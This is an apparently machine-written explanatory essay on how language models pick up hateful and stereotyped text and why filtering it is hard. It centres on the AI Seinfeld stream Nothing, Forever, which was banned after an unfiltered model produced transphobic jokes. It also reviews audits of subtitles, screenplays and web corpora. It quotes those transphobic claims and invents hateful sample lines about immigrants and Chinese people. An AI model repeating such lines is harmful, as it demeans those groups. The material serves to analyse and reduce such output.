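# Hateful and biased training text in AI-generated dialogue, and why it is hard to filter out

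## The banned AI sitcom and the terms needed to explain it

Computer programs now write dialogue for sitcoms, games and chatbots. They learn to do this from text written by people, including web pages, forum posts, books, and film and television subtitles. Some of that text is hateful, and much more of it reflects stereotypes about women, immigrants or gay people. The programs can reproduce either in the dialogue they generate. Developers try to prevent this before a program learns, while it learns, and after it has written something. Their methods help, but they let some hateful text through and can suppress harmless text.

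The programs that write this dialogue are language models, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Given "Did you hear about that new", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one to "restaurant" and a tiny one to "glacier". The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a scene. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁), where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to a different scene each time. Each line depends on the lines before it, including those the model has just produced.

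### An endless sitcom and one stand-up set

*Nothing, Forever* is an animated show that runs around the clock on the live-streaming site Twitch. Skyler Hartle and Brian Habersberger of Mismatch Media had the idea about four years before the launch. Their first cast plainly copied the 1990s sitcom *Seinfeld*: Larry Feinberg stood in for Jerry Seinfeld, and Yvonne, Fred and Kakler for Elaine, George and Kramer. The stream went live on 14 December 2022. Hartle announced it on the forum Hacker News in *Show HN*, posted under the username skytrue (2022), and wrote that software generated everything, including the camera cuts, except the artwork and the laugh track.

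By the time the show had an audience, its dialogue came from GPT-3, a family of language models that the company OpenAI rented out to developers over the internet. The makers had already connected the show to Davinci, the most capable GPT-3 model, at launch, but skytrue called it too expensive to run full time and Cartoon Brew also described it as a plan for later, so it is unclear what wrote the December dialogue. Davinci was writing the script by early February 2023, according to Gorrell's *The AI-Generated, Never-Ending Seinfeld Twitch Stream, Explained*, which relayed what Hartle had told the site TechCrunch.

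The show was a hit by the week before its suspension, when it usually had more than 8,000 simultaneous viewers and often more than 10,000, according to The Atlantic's *More Seinfeld Than Seinfeld Itself* (2023). The show's content was mostly bland: the characters repeatedly asked one another about some new restaurant, and one hoped aloud for a world in which everyone accepted each other.

On the night of Sunday, 5 February, Davinci began to fail and the show cycled through empty rooms. To stay on the air, the team switched to Curie, which *Seinfeld's Twitch Moment* describes as a smaller GPT-3 variant. Larry then performed one of his regular stand-up routines. In the transcript in Kotaku's *Twitch's Popular AI-Powered Seinfeld Show Gets Banned For Transphobia* (2023), he says he is doing a set at a club, remarks that about fifty people are there and nobody is laughing, and asks for suggestions.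 He then suggests a bit about how being transgender is "a mental illness", another about how all liberals are "secretly gay" and want to impose their will on everyone, and another about how transgender people are "ruining the fabric of society". He says he will stop because nobody is laughing, and ends by asking, "Where'd everybody go?"

Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days on 6 February but never publicly confirmed that the routine was the reason. It declined to comment to The Washington Post, citing privacy, but sent the paper an excerpt from its rules against discrimination by gender and gender identity, according to the Post's *AI generated an endless ‘Seinfeld’ parody — until it made transphobic jokes* (2023). The excerpt and the timing leave little room for another explanation. The makers appealed, and one of them attributed the suspension to "what Larry Feinberg said tonight".

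### Two accounts of the missing check

The makers gave two conflicting explanations of the incident. A staff member first wrote on the project's Discord chat server that the team used OpenAI's content moderation tools, which had "worked thus far for the Davinci model, but were not successful with Curie". Vice's *AI-Generated 'Seinfeld' Show 'Nothing Forever' Banned on Twitch After Transphobic Standup Bit* (2023) printed the full message. If the message was accurate, the tools stopped working when the show switched from Davinci to Curie.

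Later on Monday the makers changed their explanation, writing, "We mistakenly believed that we were leveraging OpenAI's content moderation system." In *Twitch Kicks AI-Generated Seinfeld Show Off Air After Not-Jerry Makes Transphobic Remark*, Gizmodo took this to mean that the system had never been in place. Hartle gave the fullest explanation to the Washington Post, saying the team had assumed that moderation was "baked into the Davinci and Curie models". OpenAI actually offered it as a separate free tool that developers had to add themselves.

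The safeguard at issue is an output filter, a rule or classifier that checks generated text before anyone sees it. A classifier is a model that scores text for some category, such as hate speech, and the developer picks a threshold above which the filter flags the text. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Acceptable text that scores 0.6 is then a false positive, and hateful text that scores 0.4 is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the hateful text but also flags more acceptable text.

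The second account is much more believable. The team gave it after looking into the matter, it makes the team look worse, and it agrees with the way OpenAI supplied the tool. It also fits an interview Hartle gave before any of this happened, during the weeks of the show's success. In Vice's *‘Nothing, Forever’ Is An Endless ‘Seinfeld’ Episode Generated by AI*, Hartle described very little human moderation beyond the filters supposedly built into GPT-3, so the mistaken belief was evidently already there. Yet the first account kept circulating. Kotaku printed both accounts, which it had received from Hartle; The Atlantic repeated the claim that Curie could not accommodate the moderation tools; and *Seinfeld's Twitch Moment* blamed looser built-in controls in Curie.

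If the first account were right, a filter had been protecting viewers from whatever Davinci generated. If the second is right, thousands of people had been watching Davinci's unfiltered dialogue, and moderation had not contributed to the show's clean record up to that night.

### The return in March

Before the show went back on the air, Mismatch Media connected it to OpenAI's moderation tool and tested the connection, especially for false negatives. Hartle told Peters, in *The AI-powered Seinfeld spoof is set to return to Twitch*, that the results looked good so far, but added that "with software, there's always variability". The makers also wanted to add a second check by giving each piece of dialogue to a language model with a series of questions about it. They would not promise that nothing similar could happen again.

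The stream resumed on 8 March 2023, running on GPT-3.5, a newer OpenAI model, with content moderation and an "audit view". The Decoder's *24/7 AI Seinfeld show is back on Twitch* (2023) reported these changes and relayed the makers' statement that there had been no further flags in the three days since the show's return. The makers had also replaced the entire cast, as The A.V. Club's *That AI generated Seinfeld show has returned from its Twitch suspension* noted, although Engadget's *The AI Seinfeld show 'Nothing, Forever' is back on Twitch* wrongly described the show as working as before. The new lead, Leo Borges, opened each episode by writing in his blog, and the show no longer had a stand-up routine.

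The makers changed the model, the filter, the characters and the type of scene all at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible for the quiet that followed. "I can't tell you why we changed the characters, unfortunately," Habersberger said some months later in 404 Media's *‘This…Is Horrible’: AI Seinfeld Fans Say It's Jumped the Shark*. By then the audience had fallen to between 30 and 70 people at a time.

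### Did the show learn from *Seinfeld* scripts?

Several news reports said the show's AI had learned from existing sitcoms. Vice wrote, without giving a source, that it "is trained on classic sitcom episodes", and Leeman, in *AI-Generated Seinfeld Banned From Twitch After Character Gets Transphobic*, described it as "learning from" *Seinfeld*. These phrases can refer to several different things that can happen to a language model, and it helps to distinguish them.

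Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict a huge body of text. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 without Mismatch Media's involvement. Behaviour training, which developers often call post-training or alignment training, may come next. It uses examples or ratings of good and bad replies to make a model follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. A customer could also pay OpenAI to train a copy of a GPT-3 model further on the customer's own texts, such as sitcom scripts. Prompting requires no further training. A prompt is the text a model receives to continue or answer, including instructions that viewers never see, and it can ask for a scene in the style of a known show.

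The makers' statements suggest that they prompted the model. In *Watch AI generate weird Seinfeld episodes about nothing, forever* (2023), PC Gamer asked whether the show worked from *Seinfeld* scripts or episodes. Hartle did not address *Seinfeld*, but answered that GPT-3 had learned from "the entire corpus of the internet" (in fact, a very large sample of it) and that the team used OpenAI's tooling for most of its outputs. *Seinfeld's Twitch Moment* also describes the makers prompting Davinci. Of the later season, Habersberger told 404 Media that the team defines the characters, their personalities and, to some extent, their relationships, as one would in a prompt, and then leaves events to the software.

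The emergency switch also suggests that the team used a prompt rather than training its own copy of Davinci on scripts. With a trained copy, it would have needed a similarly trained copy of Curie ready to continue the same show that evening. With a prompt, it only had to send the same text to Curie. The makers have neither confirmed nor denied this inference.

The launch post mentions machine-learning models that the makers built themselves, but not what those models did or what data they used, so one of the models in use in December 2022 may have been trained on *Seinfeld* scripts. The makers have not published the prompts, so nobody outside the team can say whether the prompts named the sitcom. PC Gamer's reporter noticed that the show had at one point recreated a *Seinfeld* skit, which suggests that some *Seinfeld* text reached the model. That text could have come from pretraining, through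 fan pages, transcripts or subtitles of the kind later found in other models' training sets, or equally from the prompt.

### Testing "hate in, hate out"

The press quickly blamed the training text. Engadget's *AI Seinfeld was surreal fun until it called being trans an illness* called the episode the latest example of "hate in, hate out", and Gizmodo pointed to awful content from the worst parts of the internet. The Next Web (2020) had drawn a similar conclusion more than two years earlier, when it asked GPT-3 questions about queer people, got bigoted answers, and concluded "garbage in, garbage out". During that test, the app's developer apparently blocked one of the questions, but another kept producing new answers.

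There is good reason to believe the "hate in" half. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, learned partly from web pages shared on the message board Reddit, including articles posted to r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit later banned for breaking its hate speech rules (Fortune, 2020). However, nobody has traced Larry's lines to particular pages, and those pages need not have been hateful. The claim that being transgender is a mental illness also appears in news reports about people who make it and in medical or campaigning texts that rebut it, and a model can pick up the wording from any of these.

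The slogan does not fully explain what happened that night. Davinci also learned from web text. According to Gizmodo, Curie's training data ended in 2019 and Davinci's in 2021, so their source material was not identical, but no evidence suggests that the missing two years made Curie's data more hateful. If the source material alone determined the output, Davinci should have been about as likely to write such a routine.

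The show switched from Davinci to Curie, a weaker model, just before the set. Comparing the two models' records gives only weak evidence that the switch mattered, because a rare fault can take a long time to appear. Suppose, for illustration, that Davinci had a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing something bannable in any given minute, independent of every other minute. More than a third of weeks, at 10,080 minutes each, would still pass without an incident, and the chance of an incident in a five-hour evening would be about 3 per cent. Curie seems to have been running for no more than an evening when Larry went on stage, so the timing does suggest a higher rate for Curie, but a single incident could also be bad luck.

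If Curie was worse, size may not be the reason. OpenAI sold both models in several versions, some with behaviour training and some without, and the show's makers have not said publicly which versions they used. If they used Davinci with behaviour training and Curie without it, the training could explain the difference. Researchers could have tested whether Curie was worse by sending the same stand-up prompt to each model several thousand times and counting the hateful routines. Nobody has published such an experiment, and OpenAI has since withdrawn both models.

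The prompt may also have shaped the routine. Larry opens by stating that this is his stand-up set at a club, which reads very much like an instruction repeated back. Once the text contains a silent crowd and a comedian asking for suggestions, the likely continuations include desperate and provocative ones, such as a list of inflammatory premises. The ending also follows from the set-up. It returns to "no one is laughing", which had been part of the scene since its second sentence, though Engadget found in it something that "almost seemed like an awareness" of how offensive the material was. The apartment scenes, which had no such set-up, were the bland part of the show. One routine is not enough evidence to show whether joke writing generally draws out prejudice.

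The missing output filter is the only cause the makers acknowledge as their mistake. The lack of a filter did not cause the hateful text, but it meant that neither model's output was filtered before viewers saw it. The tool would probably have caught the routine, since OpenAI offered it for identifying hateful text and the claims about transgender people are blunt. This is not certain, because the passage contains no slur and presents every claim as an idea for a joke, and the makers have not published a score for it.

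Engadget's full sentence was more careful than its catchphrase. It described chatbots trained on offensive content "without adequate moderation", which is accurate enough. The source material contained claims of this kind, the prompt allowed for them, the switch to Curie may have made them more likely, and no filter stopped the result from going out live.

These causes call for different remedies. A data filter is a rule or classifier that removes text before a model is trained on it, which changes what the model learns. Only OpenAI could have applied one to GPT-3's pretraining text. An output filter checks every new line while the show runs, but it doesn't change the model, which can write the same thing again a minute later. Mismatch Media could have installed one on the first day. If a data filter wrongly removes a harmless page, the model has one less page to learn from, and people may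 never notice. If an output filter wrongly blocks a harmless line during a live show, the software has to write another line or skip ahead while the audience waits.

Developers can also intervene between those two points by giving the model behaviour training or using guided decoding, which changes its next-token probabilities while it writes and requires no retraining. Allen School's *Garbage in, garbage out* (2020) describes early experiments with several such methods, the most effective of which only reduced offensive output.

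### Hate speech, toxicity and stereotype

Any filter needs a definition of what it should catch, and people use three words for this that are easy to confuse.

Hate speech is text that attacks or demeans people because of a trait such as race, religion or gender identity. Companies define it differently. Twitch's rules, as Kotaku summarised them, protect listed groups and cover anything from slurs to calls for "subjugation, segregation or exclusion". OpenAI's usage policy at the time, as quoted by the Washington Post, prohibited content promoting "hate based on identity".

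Toxicity is a score, usually assigned by a classifier, for how rude, abusive or hateful a text seems. It covers more than hate speech because it includes personal insults unrelated to race or religion. A stereotype is a fixed, general belief about a group. Text can convey a stereotype without using abusive words, sometimes as a compliment.

The sitcom dialogue below is invented. The toxicity column gives the score expected from a typical classifier, not a measured result.

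| Invented line | Hate speech? | Toxicity score | Stereotype? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Immigrants are vermin. The landlord should throw out every last one." | Yes | High | Yes |
| "Shut up, Fred, you useless idiot, and eat your soup." | No | High | No |
| "Give the new guy the bill. He's Chinese, he'll split it in his head." | No | Low | Yes |
| "The restaurant gave me a pager. I'm standing next to the kitchen." | No | Low | No |

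The line about the bill is hard for a filter to catch because it contains no insult, and the speaker may well mean it kindly. It works as a joke only if the audience already shares the belief that Chinese people are good at arithmetic. A filter that looks for abuse will let this line through but flag what Fred's friend says, which insults only Fred.

No single row fits all of Larry's routine. The remarks about transgender people are hate speech by the definition above, since they call the members of a group ill and destructive for belonging to it. But they contain no swearing or slurs, so a classifier that relies heavily on abusive vocabulary could score them lower than the line about Fred's soup. The remark about liberals is harder to classify, because many hate speech rules leave out political groups and "gay" works as an insult only for a listener who thinks being gay is shameful.

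## Hate and bias in scripts, subtitles and web text

Subtitle files are the best-documented route from television into a language model. Viewers extract subtitles from DVDs, Blu-ray discs and internet streams, using software that recognizes text in images, and upload them to the website OpenSubtitles.org. Pixel Envy's *A Popular A.I. Training Set Includes Data from OpenSubtitles* reports that the site had more than nine million files in over 100 languages and dialects by late 2024. Researchers had turned files from the site into a dataset, also called OpenSubtitles, intended for translation software. The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts* reported that one of them, Jörg Tiedemann, is content for AI companies to use it too.

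### *Seinfeld* in the training data

In November 2024 the journalist Alex Reisner described the dataset's contents in The Atlantic, after downloading a copy that AI companies had used. It covered more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes, including 170 episodes of *Seinfeld* (nearly the whole run), at least 616 of *The Simpsons* and all of *The Wire*. The article's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*, lists Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg among the dataset's users.

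Several of these companies had disclosed the use in their own research papers. Danshyna (2024), in *Artificial intelligence has used over 140,000 movies and TV shows for training*, named models from some of them: Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Meta's OPT, Nvidia's NeMo Megatron and a set of Apple models small enough to run on an iPhone. Apple replied that its models were for research only, and Salesforce said the data had never informed a product. These disclosures cover particular models released by 2024, so they don't show what the companies have used since.

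Many developers got the subtitles as part of The Pile, a collection of mostly English text that anyone could download. The research group EleutherAI built the 825-gibibyte collection from 22 datasets. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Pile* that they included subtitles as a source of natural dialogue and of fictional forms other than prose, which might help a model with screenwriting. Subtitles make up 1.55 per cent of the collection, slightly more than English Wikipedia, which makes up 1.53 per cent even though the compilers repeated it three times to give it more weight.

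None of this shows which texts OpenAI used to train GPT-3, the model behind *Nothing, Forever*. OpenAI is not among the companies that Reisner named, and Gao and colleagues state that GPT-3 did not learn from The Pile, so the 170 subtitle files are evidence only about other companies' models. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) reports that more than 80 per cent of the tokens gathered for GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

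The dataset also includes nonfiction. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) found hundreds of documentary films in it and more than a thousand episodes of news and documentary series, including 111 of the BBC's *Panorama*. It also contains Louis Theroux programmes, one of which is about the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation notorious for its anti-gay pickets. That programme's file contains both the members' words and the interviewer's questions.

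### What a subtitle file leaves out

A subtitle file contains short pieces of text and the times they appear on screen. It usually doesn't identify the speaker. Viewers can see who is speaking, as well as cues such as a raised eyebrow or other characters edging away. Some files include speakers' names or descriptions of sounds, usually for deaf viewers, but researchers often delete these as clutter.

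*OpenSubtitles Data* documents a program that converts subtitle files into conversations by treating each line as a reply to the line before it. The program also strips out character names and sound descriptions. It produced about 317 million English examples, with no guarantee that a line and its "reply" came from different people. Some early chatbot developers assumed that the speaker changed with every sentence, and *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019) did the same. *Fine-grained Emotion and Intent Learning in Movie Dialogues* (2020) describes a more careful attempt, in which a classifier guessed whether two neighbouring sentences belonged to the same speaker's turn. It used features such as the film's genre and the words at the end of one sentence and the start of the next.

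Subtitles also leave out laughter, which matters in comedy because it shows that a line was a joke and sometimes who the joke was on. *When to Laugh and How Hard?* (2022) had to recover the laughter in the sitcom *Friends* by running a laughter detector on the soundtrack. It ended up with 16,710 clips, of which 7,422 counted as humorous. A model trained on the subtitles alone gets the words from both kinds of clip but no sign of which ones the audience laughed at.

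### Hate in the subtitles of six films

Researchers at the University of Hamburg measured how much hate the subtitles of only six films contained (von Boguszewski, Moin and colleagues, 2021, *How Hateful are Movies?*). They took the subtitles from OpenSubtitles.org and joined sentences that had been split across screens, which gave them 10,688 lines. Paid online workers labelled each line as hateful, offensive or normal. Hateful lines were hate speech in the usual sense, while offensive lines insulted someone with profanity or other very rude language but did not attack a trait such as race or religion.

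The researchers tested 100 workers on 40 lines that experts had labelled, and kept the 13 most accurate. Three of these workers labelled each line, and the researchers used the majority label. Across all the films, 3 per cent of the lines were hateful and 13 per cent offensive, but these proportions varied greatly from film to film.

| Film | Tag on the film site IMDb | Lines | Hateful | Offensive |
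| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Django Unchained* | racism | 1,747 | 7% | 5% |
| *BlacKkKlansman* | hate-speech | 1,645 | 5% | 6% |
| *American History X* | racism | 1,565 | 3% | 13% |
| *Pulp Fiction* | racism | 1,622 | 1% | 16% |
| *South Park* (the 1999 film) | friendship | 1,046 | 1% | 14% |
| *The Wolf of Wall Street* | friendship | 3,063 | 0.1% | 19% |

The researchers chose the films by these tags, so the averages don't represent cinema in general, let alone sitcoms. Judging by the rounded percentages, about nine in ten of the hateful lines come from three films that attack racism: *Django Unchained* (a freed slave takes revenge on slaveholders), *BlacKkKlansman* (a Black detective infiltrates the Ku Klux Klan) and *American History X* (a neo-Nazi leaves the movement). Their villains use hateful language so that the audience will recoil from them. *The Wolf of Wall Street* has three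 hateful lines in total, although its salesmen are very crude about women. The low figure probably partly reflects how the workers distinguished offensive lines from hateful ones.

The workers saw the lines in order, in batches of 40, but without picture or sound. All three agreed on 81 per cent of the lines. One line that was hard to label calls something "just shit" and adds that it got out of control. It comes 26 lines after someone gives an order to shoot a Black man. A reader could label it normal, offensive or hateful, depending on whether they mind the swearing and whether they think "shit" refers to the event or to the man. Von Boguszewski and colleagues think a video clip might have cleared up such cases.

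They also trained classifiers on the labels and examined the errors. BERT, then the best-known type of neural classifier, classified 37 hateful lines as normal. Most were sarcastic and contained no hateful keyword. It also classified 60 lines labeled normal as hateful. About a third of those were hateful, and the workers had missed it. Another fifth contained the phrase "Black Power".

Classifiers trained on other kinds of text had more trouble with films. When a simple word-counting classifier trained on tweets marked a film line as hateful, the workers agreed only 11 per cent of the time. The figure for BERT, trained on the same tweets, was 63 per cent, and BERT found 63 per cent of the hateful lines. BERT still makes many errors for a tool meant to measure hate automatically in 138,000 films and episodes.

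### Bias in 35 screenplays

Screenplays keep much of the context that subtitles lose, including the speaker's name, a description of the scene and sometimes directions for delivering a line. In *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset*, Singh, Roy and colleagues (2022) looked for bias, a broader category than hate speech, in 35 screenplays. They defined bias as prejudice for or against a person or group because of social identity, and sorted it into seven categories: gender, race or ethnicity, religion, age, occupation, LGBTQ identity and other biases, such as body shaming. For each biased sentence, the annotators also recorded the target and the reason for the label.

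Of 49,117 sentences, 1,181 (2.4 per cent) were biased, as were 976 of 28,534 speeches. Race or ethnicity accounts for 443 of the biased speeches, occupation for 314, gender for 174 and LGBTQ identity for 29, with some speeches in more than one category.

The team used two annotators with expertise in American history, culture and politics because it thought the task was too hard for casual online workers. The two still often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.71 on whether a sentence was biased but only 0.44 on whether it contained a stereotype. Singh and colleagues suspect that the annotators knew too little about the history of some of the communities involved.

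The annotators saw each sentence with a description of the scene, the two speeches before it and the two after it, and notes on the main characters' age, gender, race, religion and job. They needed this context because much of the bias was implicit. In one of the *Godfather* films, a man tells Michael Corleone that he is going to be more frank than anyone in his position has ever been. The annotators labelled this as occupational bias because the man is a senator, which isn't clear from the sentence alone, and the line relies on the belief that politicians are diplomatic.

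Their standard was also very broad. In another film, a family marvels at Barack Obama's election, and one of them remarks that it is 2008 and it has happened. The dataset lists the remark as racial bias targeting Black Americans, though most viewers would find nothing prejudiced in it. The 2.4 per cent therefore includes a good deal that no one would want to keep out of a comedy or a training set. It also excludes prejudice that was present in a scene but not in anyone's words, because the team chose not to label it.

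### How much hateful text the web corpora contain

Film and television dialogue is a small part of a typical training set, and web pages are usually the largest part. Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008, and developers clean its archive to make training sets such as C4 and FineWeb. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sampled a million pages from each of these three sources and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label them.

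Their instructions separated pages about a harmful topic, called "topical", from pages that are themselves harmful, called "toxic". An encyclopedia article on the history of riots is topical, while a page promoting hatred of an ethnic group is toxic. Unlike a toxicity score, this distinction depends more on a page's purpose than on its rudeness. It also covers five kinds of harm, including pornography and guides to buying drugs. The results for hate and violence, with the totals for all five kinds, were as follows.

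| Corpus | Promotes hate or violence | Discusses hate or violence | Harmful, all five kinds | About a harm, all five kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Crawl | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 0.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Common Crawl has roughly six pages that discuss hate or violence for every one that promotes it, and FineWeb has roughly twelve. The cleaned sets contain more discussion because the cleaning favours news, health and legal pages over online shops. The cleaning also seems to be much better at removing sexual material than hate. Sexual material makes up 2.2 per cent of Common Crawl and 0.5 per cent of C4, while the share of hateful and violent pages is no lower in C4. These figures come from separate samples, though, not from the same pages before and after cleaning.

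The Common Crawl release of late 2020 had 2.6 billion pages. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, about five million of them would have promoted hate or violence.

GPT-4o's labels are least reliable for hateful or violent pages. In a test on 491 pages, two experts agreed with 73 per cent of the labels it gave in this group, and it found only 61 per cent of the pages they had put there. The main cause of error was pages that report someone else's hateful statement without supporting it. The test pages included far more harmful and borderline material than the web does, so these error rates can't be used to correct the percentages in the table. The audit covered only English.

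Altemir Marinas and colleagues object to audits of this kind because they rely on samples. They built a searchable index of four complete language sections of FineWeb-2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. The sections contain about 1.5 terabytes of Italian, German, Swiss German and French text. A search takes less than two seconds and returns the passage around each match. Researchers can use such an index to find a particular forum or slogan that a sample would probably miss. But a sample of a million pages is large enough to estimate an overall rate. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the sampling error would be only about a hundredth of a percentage point either way, far smaller than the errors in the labels.

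### Why older audits found more

An earlier audit gave figures about twenty times as high. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) applied three methods of detecting hate speech to 5.8 million pages from the late-2020 release. A classifier trained on tweets and forum posts flagged 4.02 per cent of the pages, and a BERT classifier trained on social media flagged 5.24 per cent. A list of hateful terms flagged 6.38 per cent when a page had to contain at least three of them, 17.78 per cent when one was enough, and 1.16 per cent when the minimum was ten.

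The three main figures are similar, but the methods often flagged different pages. The term list picked up slurs, the first classifier also found debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages BERT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano also sorted the pages by how closely they resembled good writing, such as Wikipedia. At least one hateful term appeared in 18.95 per cent of pages in the closest third and 17.19 per cent of pages in the least similar third, probably because careful writers quote hateful terms when they discuss prejudice.

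The older methods looked for hateful wording, while the newer one assessed whether a page promotes hate or violence, so the drop from 4–6 per cent in 2021 to 0.2–0.3 per cent in 2025 is not evidence that the web has become less hateful. Other studies also show how much the method affects the result. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compares a toxicity classifier with lists of offensive terms. In The Pile, the classifier flags 8.27 per cent of documents and the lists flag 7.67 per cent. In C4, the classifier flags 5.75 per cent but the lists flag only 0.01 per cent, presumably because C4's makers had already removed pages containing listed words. The lists also flag 17 per cent of a collection of scientific papers, a higher share than in any ordinary web corpus in the comparison.

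The share of text flagged as toxic also depends on how much text is counted as one unit. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that in the training data of Gopher, DeepMind's language model, only 0.8 per cent of passages of up to 100 tokens scored above 0.5 for toxicity. If each passage on a web page independently has a 0.8 per cent chance of being flagged, a page of ten passages has a 1 − 0.992¹⁰ chance, or about 7.7 per cent, of containing at least one flagged passage. The same text can therefore give a rate of 0.8 per cent or nearly 8 per cent, depending on whether passages or pages are counted. A novel, with hundreds of passages, would almost certainly contain a flagged one. Length may partly explain why *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) rates books as the most toxic type of text, though it also rates much of their writing as high in quality.

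### One scene, counted several ways

An invented sitcom scene shows how these counting rules affect comedy. Walter, a landlord, has dinner with his daughter at a restaurant run by immigrants.

| Subtitle | What the audience sees and hears | Label for the line alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Don't eat here. Immigrants are dirty and they steal." | Walter says this with his mouth full. Laughter. | Hateful |
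| "That's your third plate." | His daughter counts the dishes. Laughter. | Acceptable |
| "Immigrants are all thieves!" | Walter pats his empty pocket. | Hateful |
| "You left your wallet in the restroom, sir." | The owner returns it with the money inside. A long laugh. | Acceptable |
| "Immigrants are dirty and they steal." | The daughter imitates her father. Applause. | Hateful |
| "Could I get the dumplings again?" | Walter says this very quietly. Laughter. | Acceptable |

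Any viewer can tell that Walter is the target of the joke. But in a line-by-line count, the scene comes out as 50 per cent hateful, a far higher rate than any film in the Hamburg study. The daughter's line is the most misleading. It is the sharpest mockery in the scene, but in the subtitles it reads as agreement with Walter, from her or from anyone else at the table. The only signs of the mockery are her voice and the applause, which the subtitle file doesn't include.

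The result changes under other rules. If one hateful line is enough to flag a document, the scene is 100 per cent hateful. The 2021 term list would probably flag nothing, because nobody uses a slur. Under the 2025 instructions, the scene should count as a page about prejudice and add nothing to the hateful total. However, GPT-4o might misjudge it, because a script that repeats hateful remarks to ridicule them resembles the news reports that the model tended to misjudge.

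Each percentage above is the share of lines, passages or pages that met a particular rule, and most of those rules apply whether or not the writer agrees with the words. This is a bigger problem when the counts are small, because a few scenes can change the percentage a lot. *Pulp Fiction* has 16 hateful lines in total, and six scenes like Walter's would have 18.

The mocked lines can still do harm as training text. A model that learns to predict this scene learns that "dirty" can follow "immigrants are", whoever is speaking. It may also learn that embarrassment tends to follow a remark like Walter's, but only if enough of the scene stays together to show the pattern.

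The counts can also be too low. A scene built on the joke about the Chinese friend and the restaurant bill would score zero on both a line-by-line hate count and the 2021 term list, even if the audience laughed along with the stereotype. Annotators like those who worked on the screenplays would probably catch it.

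## How source material reaches generated dialogue

A language model learns hateful wording and grammar through the same calculation. During pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.1 if p was 90 per cent and 9.2 if p was 0.01 per cent. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

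Suppose "immigrants are" occurs 1,000 times in the source material, followed by "welcome" 600 times, "arriving" 390 times and "dirty" 10 times. If the model gives these words the probabilities a, b and c, its average penalty is −(0.60 log a + 0.39 log b + 0.01 log c). The penalty is lowest when a, b and c equal 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the proportions in the text. A model that gave "dirty" a probability of one in a million would receive a penalty of 13.8 each time the word appeared, instead of 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model to predict the hateful word as often as people wrote it. The penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true or whether its author approved of it.

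### How context changes the odds

Long passages rarely repeat word for word, so the model can't rely on finding an exact match in its training text. It uses the same parameters for every text, and similar passages get similar predictions. A context that reads like a hostile rant therefore makes the model more likely to continue it as one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.1 per cent of all the lines in a training set are hateful, but 5 per cent of the lines in rant-like stand-up are. A model that has learned both rates will write about 1 hateful line in every 1,000 lines of general dialogue and about 50 in every 1,000 lines of rant-like stand-up. If such stand-up makes up 1 per cent of the training set, it contains half of all the hateful lines, and the rate in the rest of the set is about 0.05 per cent.

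A scene can also slide from ordinary comedy into a rant. Let r be the probability, given the text so far, that the scene is a rant. The chance that the next line is hateful is r × 5% + (1 − r) × 0.05%. An opening about a comedian in a silent club might put r at 10%, making that chance about 0.5%. If the comedian then sneers at some group, r might rise to 60% and the chance to 3%. Real models don't calculate r as a separate number, but each new line depends on the lines already generated, so one hateful line makes another more likely. This could explain why Larry Feinberg offered several inflammatory premises in a row.

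### An early test on Twitter conversations

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, tested whether models reproduce the hate in their training text. They ran a classifier over four collections of conversations, then trained two small dialogue models, HRED and VHRED, on the Twitter collection. They gave the models Twitter conversations held back from training and ran the same classifier over the replies.

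| Text | Hate speech | Offensive language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit politics discussions | 2.38% | 4.50% |
| Film dialogue | 0.66% | 2.28% |
| Twitter conversations (the training text) | 0.63% | 3.63% |
| Technical support chats | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| HRED, random sampling | 0.65% | 4.06% |
| VHRED, random sampling | 0.47% | 3.60% |
| HRED, likeliest reply | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| VHRED, likeliest reply | 0.06% | 0.48% |

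With random sampling, both models produced hate speech at rates close to those in their training text. They produced far less when the software looked for the most likely reply instead. HRED's count of flagged replies fell from 4,889 to 38, out of roughly 750,000.

How often a model produces hateful replies depends partly on decoding, the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability. Beam search keeps a handful of the most probable partial replies, extends each one, and outputs the most probable complete reply it finds. Suppose a model's most probable reply is "I don't know", at 2 per cent, and 60 different hateful replies have a probability of 0.01 per cent each. Random sampling will produce a hateful reply about six times in a thousand. Beam search will output "I don't know" every time, because each hateful reply is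 far less probable on its own.

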